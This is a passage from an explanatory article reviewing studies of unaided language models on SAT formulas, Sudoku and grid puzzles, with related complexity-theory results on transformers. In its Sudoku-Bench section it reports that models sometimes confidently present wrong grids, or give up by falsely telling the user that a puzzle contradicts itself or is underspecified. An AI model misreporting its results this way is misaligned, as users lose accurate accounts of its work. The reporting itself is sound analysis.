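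All six models solved the first two levels. Most failed from level 3 on, either with a wrong assignment or without any complete answer, but GPT-5 Pro had a perfect pass rate up to level 6. This is the strongest result for an unaided model in any of these studies. However, Utsho and colleagues do not state how many variables or clauses each level has, or how many formulas they used. GPT-5 Pro was well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and the others on these formulas, but it is unclear from these results how close it came to matching a solver.

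The same model did badly on Sudoku. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved any of the Sudoku puzzles, and only at level 1. This isn't comparable to the six levels of SAT, because a level measures difficulty within one kind of puzzle. A 9×9 grid is a large problem even at level 1, with 729 SAT variables, although the clues settle many of them immediately. Srivastava and colleagues saw a similar effect of size in models that solved 80–90% of 4×4 grids but fewer than 10% of 9×9 grids.

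### Why a high accuracy can mean nothing

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, May 2026) is the most careful test of whether models can correctly judge if a formula is satisfiable. It tested 12 models on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. The first experiment used 75-variable formulas, with 320 generated at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable.

Most models answered "satisfiable" regardless of the ratio of clauses to variables. They were right almost every time at 3.5 clauses per variable, which is below the phase transition, where most formulas are satisfiable. They were wrong almost every time at 5 and above, where most formulas are unsatisfiable. Accuracy fell because the correct answer changed, not because the models' ability did, so a test using only formulas with few clauses per variable would have shown excellent results.

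GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as the number of clauses rose, though it fell later and more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas. The prompt also asked each model how many choices and backtracks it had made. A solver's counts peak near the phase transition, but the models' reported counts did not, so they probably don't reflect any real search.

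Hazra and colleagues found that accuracy recovered on formulas with many clauses, but here it did not. The two results are compatible because Hazra and colleagues used very small formulas with up to eleven clauses per variable, where unsatisfiability is easy to spot or to guess from the length. An unsatisfiable formula with 75 variables and 5.5 clauses per variable looks much like a satisfiable one, and proving it unsatisfiable takes substantial reasoning.

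Accuracy can be misleading even on a test with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, which readers can easily mistake for half the ability of a perfect solver. The two kinds of formula may also differ in some superficial way, such as length, that lets a model tell them apart without solving them.

### Paired formulas

Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite answers. They began with unsatisfiable formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable. Such formulas are uncommon at these low ratios, so they generated random formulas and threw away the satisfiable ones. Then they changed each remaining formula slightly, by flipping the sign of one literal, swapping in a different variable or deleting a clause, until MiniSAT found a solution.

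The formula used earlier to explain certificates shows how little it takes. Its five clauses have no solution:

$$(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (x_1)$$

If the last clause becomes $(\lnot x_1)$, setting $x_1$ false satisfies all five clauses. The two formulas have the same length and variables, so a model can't distinguish them by counting clauses.

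A model scores on a pair only if it gets both verdicts right. Zhang and colleagues call the share of such pairs the Accurate Differentiation Rate. Different ways of answering give very different results on the two measures:

| Way of answering | Accuracy | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0% |
| A coin toss for each formula | 50% | 25% |
| Right on all satisfiable formulas and 60% of unsatisfiable ones | 80% | 60% |

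In general, let $r_S$ be the share of satisfiable formulas that a model judges correctly, and $r_U$ the share of unsatisfiable ones. Then

$$\max(0,\; r_S + r_U - 1) \;\le\; \text{pair score} \;\le\; \min(r_S, r_U) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(r_S + r_U).$$

The last expression is ordinary accuracy on a balanced set, so the pair score can never be higher. It also can't exceed the model's accuracy on the kind of formula it handles worse, so a bias towards one answer always lowers the pair score. The lower limit comes from counting errors. If a model is right on 90% of satisfiable formulas and 85% of unsatisfiable ones, it gets at most 25% of the pairs wrong, so its pair score is at least 75%.

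With 70 pairs at each size, scores were close to 100% for the smallest formulas, those with five to ten variables. At 25 variables, GPT-5 judged 79% of pairs correctly. Ordinary models typically scored below 20%, worse than coin tosses, even though their accuracy on individual formulas was still around 50%. Most again answered "satisfiable" to nearly everything.

At 50 variables, GPT-5's pair score was 35%, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The 35% must refer to completed pairs, because the score could not be above 20% if unfinished runs counted as errors. GPT-5 therefore judged at most about 7% of all pairs correctly, though more time might have raised that figure. Zhang and colleagues left the result out of their main plot because so few runs had finished.

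These formulas are small for a SAT solver. Twenty-five variables allow about 34 million assignments, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Fifty variables allow about $10^{15}$, which makes exhaustive search impractical, but solvers can still handle formulas of that size. MiniSAT labeled every formula in the study, including some with 140 variables.

### Unsatisfiable formulas on their own

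Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on only unsatisfiable formulas, again with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable. The share that models recognized as unsatisfiable fell as formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the ordinary models, some of which recognized almost none of the larger formulas.

This test has the opposite weakness to one of satisfiable formulas, because a model that always answers "unsatisfiable" would get full marks. The researchers tested o1 on up to 140 variables. In the 75-variable experiment, it was more inclined than the other leading models to answer "unsatisfiable", so bias may explain some of its success here, and the paired results are more trustworthy.

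Even in the paired test, models had to give values for the variables if a formula was satisfiable, but only a verdict if it was not, without showing why no solution existed. Models with higher pair scores also tended to give valid assignments more often, which suggests that their verdicts were not pure guesswork. There is no such check for the unsatisfiable formula in each pair, where the verdict could follow from a complete search, an incomplete one that happened to find nothing, or no search at all.

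### Number of variables, difficulty and wording

The number of variables does not fully explain these failures. On pairs of 2-SAT formulas, GPT-5 did very well at 50 variables, the size at which most of its 3-SAT runs timed out. The comparison is imperfect because a 2-SAT formula near its phase transition has far fewer clauses than a 3-SAT formula with the same number of variables. Still, it suggests that GPT-5 could keep track of 50 variables when each deduction led directly to the next, but struggled when it had to try alternatives. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, failed on almost all 2-SAT pairs with more than ten variables.

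Models also did worse when the problem was restated. Zhang and colleagues turned their 3-SAT formulas into vertex cover problems, which ask whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. Each new problem has the same answer as the original formula, but GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables dropped from 79% to about 27%. Some of the drop may come from size, since the textbook translation creates two points for each variable and three for each clause, or more than 300 points here. Across all the models, the verdicts on a formula and its vertex cover version matched 75% of the time. When they differed, the verdict on the formula was correct in 73% of cases.

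## How well do unaided models solve Sudoku and similar grid puzzles?

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of 50 very hard 9×9 Sudokus without tools. In the spring of 2025, leading models could solve almost no 9×9 puzzles. Other results from 2026 range from 0% to 100%. Scores depend on how hard the puzzles are, how many tokens the model is allowed to write, and how new the model is.

### Sudoku-Bench

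*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku et al., 2025) tests models without tools on 100 puzzles: 15 on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 grids and 70 on 9×9 grids. Twenty of the 9×9 puzzles are ordinary Sudokus, made by hand at Nikoli, the Japanese publisher that gave the puzzle its name. The other 80 puzzles are variants with extra rules, such as requiring digits to rise along a line or add up to a given total.

Sudoku variants often start with few digits or none, so there is no obvious cell to fill first. The solver has to find a "break-in", a first deduction that comes from the way the rules interact. In the puzzle Ascension, the grid starts empty, equal digits can't be a knight's move apart, and the digits along each arrow must add up to the digit in the arrow's circle. Together these rules put five circled digits in increasing order and force one of them to be 6. An expert found this break-in after about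 four and a half minutes and solved the puzzle in about 35.

No model that Seely and colleagues tried made progress on Ascension. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon began guessing and skipped some possibilities. To test whether one circle could hold a 3, it placed 1 and then 2 along the arrow, reached a contradiction, and ruled out 3 without trying 2 and then 1.

Each model had one attempt per puzzle. These are the shares solved when the model had to give the whole solution in a single answer:

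| Model | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 73% | 7% | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 13% | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Of the 14 puzzles o3-mini solved, eleven were 4×4, one was 6×6 and two were 9×9. In a second version of the test, models could place a few digits at a time and see the updated grid, but the attempt ended at the first wrong digit. This format hardly helped on large grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits per 9×9 puzzle and solved none.

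In most failures, the model confidently presented a wrong solution. Sometimes a model gave up, claimed that the rules contradicted each other, or said that information was missing. Seely and colleagues suspect that the last claim comes from training data full of ordinary Sudokus, which always have at least 17 clues. Sakana AI (2025), which created the benchmark, described another pattern in its project announcement. A model would fill most of the grid with seemingly consistent digits, reach a contradiction near the end, and then either hand over the nearly finished grid or tell the user that the puzzle was underspecified.

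Projects of AI's *GPT-5 becomes first AI to solve full 9x9 puzzles* reports that GPT-5 later raised the record to 33%, nearly double the previous best. The title is wrong, since o3-mini had already solved two 9×9 puzzles. GPT-5 still led in March 2026, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed its scores as 80% on 4×4 grids and 25.7% on 9×9 grids. Those scores correspond to 12 solved 4×4 puzzles and 18 solved 9×9 puzzles. If both newsletters describe the same run, GPT-5 also solved three 6×6 puzzles.

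Solving eighteen 9×9 puzzles is a big advance on solving two. It is unclear whether GPT-5 became much better at finding break-ins or mainly better at ordinary Sudoku, because 20 of the 70 puzzles are ordinary Sudokus and neither newsletter reports how many of the 18 it solved were variants.

### Sudoku-Extreme in April and October 2026

Sudoku-Extreme uses standard Sudoku rules, but its puzzles need far more search than Sudoku-Bench's handmade Sudokus. In 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* reported that o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 all scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme.

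*Lattice Deduction Transformers* contains two rounds of tests on newer models. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each tried 200 puzzles and solved none. In October, three other models tried 50 puzzles each:

| Model | Solved | Output tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 |

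The prompt gave the puzzle as nine rows of digits, with 0 for an empty cell, and told the model to reply with only the completed grid. In October the models could reason at length before replying. The researchers set the reasoning effort to "high" and allowed up to 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle.

GPT-6.1 Sol solved the fewest puzzles but cost the least per solved puzzle, at about $0.43, compared with about $1.89 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about $2.09 for GPT-6 Astra. A specialized solver finishes such puzzles in microseconds on a laptop.

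Fifty puzzles is a small sample. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen puzzles, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $n = 50$ and $p$ near one half, this is about 14 percentage points either way, so the 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 68%. GPT-6 Astra's lead of seven puzzles over Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be luck, although its lead of twelve over GPT-6.1 Sol probably isn't. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would be more precise because all three models worked on the same 50 puzzles, but the paper gives only totals.

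Luck can't explain the difference between April and October. A model able to solve just 1.5% of these puzzles would have only about a 5% chance of failing all 200. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better models, because the paper doesn't report the reasoning settings for April. If the April models reasoned briefly or not at all, they had to write 81 digits with little or no intermediate work, which is much harder.

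In an experiment on that task from the same paper, researchers trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles to write the completed grid without any reasoning. It solved none of 256 test puzzles. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 99% with one randomly chosen cell blank, 56% with 16 blanks and 9% with 32, even though grids with random blanks are much easier than real puzzles with the same number of blanks. GPT-5.4 is a far stronger model, so these figures do not transfer to it directly. But they make it plausible that the April scores of zero were partly due to settings, and the whole gain can't be credited to the models.

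### Missing answers and wrong answers

A model can fail by giving a wrong grid or by giving no grid at all. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports enough detail to separate many of the October failures:

| Model | Solved | Token limit or service error | Repeated digit | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 11 | 12 | 5 |

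The last column counts the rest of the 50 puzzles. It includes some grids in which the model changed a clue and some valid grids that differ from the solution. These are the same kind of error, because a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has only one solution, so any other valid grid must conflict with a clue.

Claude Opus 5.5's 14 missing answers were all due to the 100,000-token limit. Those attempts used 1.4 million tokens, more than half of its total for the test. It averaged about 32,000 tokens on the other 36 puzzles. With a higher limit, its score could have been from 54% to 82%, depending on how many of the 14 it solved. The top of that range is unlikely because the puzzles it couldn't finish were probably harder than average.

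Service errors, by contrast, caused the missing answers from the two GPT models. The researchers ran all the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to the companies hosting them, and some requests failed after as long as 52 minutes. We can't be sure whether the models could have solved those puzzles. Without the errors, GPT-6 Astra would have scored between 68% and 80%, and GPT-6.1 Sol between 44% and 66%.

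GPT-6.1 Sol's twelve grids with repeated digits are clearer evidence of faulty reasoning, because the model had time to finish them and could have found the errors by checking the rows, columns and boxes.

Earlier models also failed either by giving wrong answers or by giving none. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports that no model solved any Sudoku in its tests, even when the prompt suggested solving strategies. General-purpose models answered quickly and wrongly. The reasoning models o1, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept writing intermediate steps until the attempt ended, and never produced a final grid. By October 2026, reasoning models often did produce a final grid, and it was usually right. GPT-6 Astra solved at least 77% of the puzzles on which it returned an answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 at least 75%.

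### Snowflake Sudokus and mazes

The October models did much better on Snowflake Sudokus. These puzzles consist of hexagons joined edge to edge, each divided into six triangular cells that take the digits 1 to 6. No digit may repeat within a hexagon or among the six cells around a point where three hexagons meet. Each puzzle has its own layout, which the prompt describes by listing the groups of cells whose digits must all differ.

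GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 50 of their Snowflake puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 48. The three models used between 2,300 and 3,800 tokens per puzzle on average and took less than a minute. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 13 times as many tokens on a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle as on a Snowflake puzzle.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* calls these Snowflake puzzles "hard" because naked and hidden singles alone can't solve them, but a simple solver like Norvig's needs only three guesses on the median puzzle. The puzzles are also smaller than a standard Sudoku. One with eight hexagons has 48 cells and six possible digits, compared with 81 cells and nine digits. The models can therefore apply unfamiliar constraints reliably, and even handle a little guessing, when the search is short.

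The April models also solved none of their 200 Snowflake puzzles, which came from an earlier version of the generator. The two rounds are therefore not directly comparable, but the earlier set used one fixed layout for each size and included puzzles with extra clues, which make a puzzle easier. Models released a few months later solved almost every hard Snowflake puzzle in a few thousand tokens, so it would be surprising if GPT-5.4 couldn't solve a single puzzle from the earlier set with ample reasoning. This is another reason to suspect that the April settings, or perhaps a problem with the answer format, caused the failures.

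Output format affected scores on Maze-Hard, the third benchmark in the October test. The model receives a 30×30-character maze and must return it with a shortest path marked from start to goal. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%. For each model, 14 to 21 of the 50 answers contained a path that reached the goal but was too long. Another 16 to 18 were malformed grids, nearly always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30.

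A missing character makes the answer wrong even if the model found a shortest path, so the maze scores reflect both finding a path and copying 900 characters exactly. A Sudoku grid has only 81 digits to copy, and repeated digits or changed clues were much more of a problem there than malformed rows.

### Twenty-one puzzles at four levels

The Snowflake and Sudoku-Extreme results compare two kinds of puzzle. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead varied the difficulty within each of 21 kinds of grid puzzle, using generators from Simon Tatham's free puzzle collection. One of them is Tents, in which the player places a tent beside every tree without letting two tents touch. They used five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels, or 105 puzzles per level, and a program checked the solutions.

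| Level | GPT-5 solved | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 solved | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
| Human easy | 69.5% | 10,180 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
| Human normal | 58.1% | 17,274 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Human hard | 5.7% | 19,862 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

GPT-5 was the best of the four models at every level, but it solved only six of the 105 puzzles at the hardest level. Kimi K2 solved one, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3 235B solved none. GPT-5 would average 54% over all four levels, but that figure misrepresents its performance on nearly all of these puzzles.

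Kimi K2 wrote about three times as much as GPT-5 on the hardest puzzles and solved fewer. Berdoz and colleagues take such results as a sign of fundamental limits that more computation alone won't remove. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares different models, each writing as much as it normally would, and one that writes more may simply be less efficient. GPT-5's accuracy fell by a factor of ten between the last two difficulty levels, while its output grew by only 15%. They did not test GPT-5 with a larger token budget on the same puzzles, so it is unclear whether it would have solved more of them.

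### Token budgets and model dates

A low score can also come from a tight limit on output. *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* (Karasawa and Ichikawa, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 handmade Nikoli Sudokus, the collection from which Sudoku-Bench takes its 20 ordinary puzzles. The models solved between 0% and 4%. These puzzles have about 56 empty cells on average, the same as Sudoku-Extreme, but require much less search. A small specialized network solved 98% of the Nikoli puzzles and 55% of Sudoku-Extreme.

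The models could write at most 8,192 tokens per answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, had to return the whole grid at once, it ran out of tokens on most of the puzzles and solved none. When Karasawa and Ichikawa removed the limit, the model still solved only 2%.

Placing one digit per turn helped a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved four puzzles this way and none in a single answer. On average, it placed 4.9 digits correctly before making a mistake or stopping, which is less than a tenth of the way through the grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.6 digits.

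A limit of 8,192 tokens would affect the October models much more on Sudoku-Extreme than on Snowflake Sudoku. Every model averaged less than half that many tokens on Snowflake Sudoku, so their scores there would probably change little. On Sudoku-Extreme, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged more than twice the limit and Claude Opus 5.5 about six times the limit, so many attempts would end without an answer. Scores depend more on the token limit as puzzles get harder, so results that don't state the limit are especially difficult to interpret on hard puzzles.

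A result is only as current as the model tested, which can be much older than the paper. Berdoz and colleagues' June 2026 paper tested GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The newest model in Karasawa and Ichikawa's March 2026 paper dates from September 2025. GPT-5 Pro, which Utsho and colleagues tested in their April 2026 paper, was also from 2025. None of these papers tested the models that solved about half to two thirds of Sudoku-Extreme in October 2026.

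## How much computation can a language model do before it answers?

A language model does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token it generates. If it answers immediately, it does no more of this computation for a hard formula than for an easy one of the same length. Writing out its reasoning first removes this limit, because each extra token adds more computation. In principle, a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, can carry out a complete backtracking search in text, but training may not produce one that does.

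### One pass through the layers

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the text so far. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

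The hardware can process all positions in a layer at the same time, but it has to run the layers in order because each layer uses the previous one's output. Designers choose the number of layers before training, and it stays the same for every input. A longer formula therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps, and a harder formula of the same length gets the same amount of computation as an easier one.

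Unit propagation, the solver's rule for deriving forced values, shows why sequential steps matter. Take a formula that begins

$$(x_1) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_3 \lor x_4) \land \dots$$

Here $x_1$ must be true, which forces $x_2$, which forces $x_3$, and so on. A solver follows the chain one link at a time, but a transformer could take a shortcut. One layer could work out that $x_1$ leads to $x_3$ and $x_3$ leads to $x_5$, and the next could combine these into a step from $x_1$ to $x_5$. Each layer would double the number of links covered, so ten layers could cover about a thousand. A model with a fixed number of layers could therefore follow a long chain, but only up to some limit, and the shortcut gets much harder when one value forces several others.

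A single layer also has limited room for information. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied questions that combine two facts, such as "Turing was born in London" and "London is in the UK". They proved that one layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p,$$

where $n$ is the number of people and places, $H$ the number of attention units working in parallel, $d$ the length of the vector each unit produces, and $p$ the number of bits per value. For an illustrative layer with 32 units, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit values, the right-hand side is 66,048, so the theorem applies only when $n$ exceeds roughly 5,300. It also breaks down for two or more layers. Limits on whole transformers need a different kind of argument.

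### What a fixed number of layers can compute

That argument compares transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. TC$^0$ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows only polynomially with input length. Enough processors working in parallel can solve these problems in a constant number of steps.

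Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass through a transformer falls within TC$^0$, assuming the network's internal values have about $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of $n$ tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than practical models use.

TC$^0$ includes multiplication, division, and checking a 3-SAT solution. The checking circuit for a given formula has depth only two, with one OR gate per clause and an AND gate that joins them. Finding a solution appears to need more, but nobody has proved this, and every negative result for SAT depends on an unproved assumption.

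Two more classes come into these assumptions. L contains the problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, enough to remember a few positions in the input but not a value for every variable. NL has the same memory limit but allows guessing, and a "yes" counts if some sequence of guesses confirms it. The classes form a chain in which each contains the one before:

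$$TC^0 \subseteq L \subseteq NL \subseteq P \subseteq NP$$

Peng and colleagues show that a program can compute a transformer's pass in logarithmic memory, because it can recalculate intermediate values instead of storing them. A single pass therefore cannot solve any problem outside L. This gives the following results, all of which concern solving every formula of every size:

| Problem | One pass cannot solve it unless | Source |
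|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | TC$^0$ = NP | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Horn-SAT | TC$^0$ = P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Horn-SAT | L = P | Peng and colleagues |
| 2-SAT | L = NL | Peng and colleagues |

In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one variable without a negation. Unit propagation solves these formulas without guessing. It sets every forced value and, if no contradiction appears, the remaining variables can all be set to false. If the assumptions are right, a single pass through the model therefore fails on some large formulas even when solving them requires only propagation.

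Most complexity theorists expect all four equalities to be false. They also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis until it was refuted in October 2026, but none of the results in the table depends on it. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-generated results up to 7 October, includes a proof that randomness does not let programs solve more problems in logarithmic memory, but it has no heading in theoretical computer science on L versus NL or TC$^0$ versus P.

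The bigger weakness is that the results apply only to "large enough" inputs, and nobody knows how large that is. Peng and colleagues call such results "mere warnings". These results cannot explain why ordinary models made mistakes on 2-SAT formulas with ten variables or fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal also exclude models that use their own earlier output, as models do when they reason in text.

### A Sudoku model without written reasoning

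The Qwen3.5-0.8B experiment from *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, in which a small language model had to write the completed grid as 81 digits without any reasoning, gives evidence at realistic sizes. The researchers trained seven copies, each on 1,000 puzzles. One copy trained on natural Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. For the other six, the researchers took the solutions of the same puzzles and blanked a fixed number of random cells. They then gave each copy 256 test puzzles of its own kind and 32 attempts at each:

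| Blank cells | Correct on one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| Natural puzzles (45 to 64) | 0% | 0% |

The model gets more than one pass here, because it writes the grid piece by piece and can use the digits it has already written. But it has no space for intermediate work, so it must fill in the first blank cell before it has written anything about the later ones, and it cannot change that digit afterward.

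Accuracy falls partly because each additional blank is another chance to make a mistake. If errors in different cells were independent, an accuracy of about 93% per blank cell would produce the 8.7% at 32 blanks. At the same accuracy per cell, a puzzle with 56 blanks would be solved correctly about 1.4% of the time, which is more than 100 correct grids in the 8,192 attempts at natural puzzles. None of those attempts succeeded, so each cell in the natural puzzles must also be harder to fill on average. This makes sense, since natural puzzles require long chains of deduction and puzzles with random blanks usually don't.

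Formatting errors do not explain why the model solved no natural puzzles either. By the end of training, 55% of its answers to these puzzles were not a single 81-digit string, but it also solved none earlier in training, when the share was only 0.6%.

The results do not transfer directly to larger models, which have more layers and far more knowledge from their original training. This model did not learn to solve hard puzzles from 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, but the results do not show that the number of layers was the reason.

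A second result in the paper bears more directly on the number of layers. The paper's own specialized network, with about a thousandth of Qwen's parameters, learned to solve over 96% of natural puzzles from 1,000 examples without any added variations. It runs the same four layers 16 times in each call, and a search calls it repeatedly. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 99.9% to 48% in a version trained to run the layers only once per call, and four times as much training did not close the gap. Both versions had the same number of weights, so most of the gap came from the difference in sequential computation.

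### What written steps add

A language model can do more sequential computation by writing out steps before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and $T$ written steps can solve any problem that circuits with $T$ gates can solve, whatever the circuits' depth. The result holds for any $T$ that grows polynomially with the length of the input.

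In this construction, the transformer computes one gate per token. Suppose a circuit with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ first computes "not $x_1$" and then "$x_2$ and not $x_1$". On the first pass, the network uses attention to read $x_1$, negates it and writes the result as a token. On the second pass, it reads that token and $x_2$ and writes the final answer. Writing the intermediate result as a token feeds it back into the first layer, so it can go through all the layers again.

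The content of the tokens is therefore essential. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. It also isn't enough for the number of steps to grow only as $\log n$. A circuit can then try every possible sequence of written tokens in parallel, so the transformer stays within its single-pass limits.

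They also trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects. One group learned to write the intermediate arrangements. Another was given the same arrangements as extra training targets but could not use them as input for later steps. The group that wrote the steps solved the task well, while accuracy without written steps was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing. Both groups got the same information during training, so the benefit came from using the written results in later steps.

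The theorem has two limits that matter for 3-SAT. First, it allows a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit built into the network's position signals, so it does not show that one model can work at every size. Second, nobody knows a family of polynomial-size circuits for 3-SAT. Writing out intermediate work lets a model search for a solution, but the search may still take exponentially many steps.

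### A transformer that backtracks in text

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, designed a transformer that carries out such a search by following DPLL, a backtracking procedure with unit propagation. It writes each choice, forced value and backtrack as a token. They proved that, for any maximum number of variables $p$ and any maximum number of clauses, a network with seven layers and five attention heads per layer can decide every 3-SAT formula within those limits.

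Each pass tests all the clauses at once. For every clause, the network counts the literals that are not yet false. A count of zero means a contradiction, and a count of one means that the remaining literal has to be true, if it has no value yet. Take the small formula from the account of DPLL:

$$(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$$

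With $x_1$ and $x_2$ true, the counts are 1, 1 and 2. Suppose the network writes the forced value "$x_3$ true". On the next pass, the count for $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$ is zero, so the network writes a backtrack token.

A solver would now erase the failed values, but a transformer cannot erase text. This one ignores the values before the latest backtrack token instead, and writes out again the ones it wants to keep. That makes backtracking cost up to $p$ tokens each time. In the worst case, the whole search takes

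$$p \cdot 2^{p+1}$$

tokens, which is about 42 million for 20 variables. Propagation usually keeps the search far shorter. In the tests, no search took more than $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$ tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables.

Pan and colleagues ran these tests on a working network. They wrote the procedure as a program and converted it directly into weights with their own tool, without any training. The network correctly classified all 102,000 test formulas, which had four to 20 variables and were close to the phase transition. A third of the formulas came from pairs that differed in a single literal, where only one of the two was satisfiable.

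### What training finds

The hand-built network proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them, so Pan and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, to imitate written searches. Each training set had 500,000 examples, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables.

On new formulas within the range of sizes used in training, at least 99% of the verdicts were correct, even when the formulas were generated differently from the training examples. The written searches were less reliable. In the worst case, only 86% of them were valid at every step, but 99.8% of the verdicts were right, so nearly all the searches with an invalid step still reached the correct verdict.

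Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training. The training formulas used shuffled variable names that covered every name up to 20, so unfamiliar symbols did not cause the drop. The networks had learned a procedure that worked at the sizes used in training, but not a general method for solving SAT.

Pan and colleagues see this as support for their theory, in which the size of the network depends on the number of variables. Their hand-built network suggests another explanation, because a single set of weights handled every size from four to 20. A transformer can therefore represent a search that works on both ten and 15 variables, and training on up to ten variables failed to find it. (The trained networks encode positions differently, so the comparison is not exact.)

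Even with half a million correct examples of exactly the right procedure, these networks did not learn a search that works on problems of every size. An existence proof is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose language model has learned one. But these networks were tiny by current standards, and large reasoning models learn from far more varied material and from rewards for correct answers, so this failure does not set a limit for them.

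### How much search fits in a token budget?

Even a model that searches perfectly has to pay for each step in tokens. Suppose it spends 50 tokens on each node of the search tree, meaning each partial solution it examines, and can write 100,000 tokens in total, the cap in the October 2026 Sudoku tests. Then it can visit

$$100{,}000 / 50 = 2{,}000$$

nodes. A full binary tree with eleven levels has $2^{11} - 1 = 2{,}047$ nodes, so the budget covers roughly ten two-way choices in a row if the model has to explore every combination. These figures are illustrative, and real costs per node vary widely. Doubling the budget adds only one level.

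Choosing well which cell to guess next helps far more than raising the token limit. At 50 tokens per guess, the basic Sudoku solver would use about 68 million tokens on a hard puzzle. Always guessing in the cell with the fewest candidates would reduce that to about 32,000.

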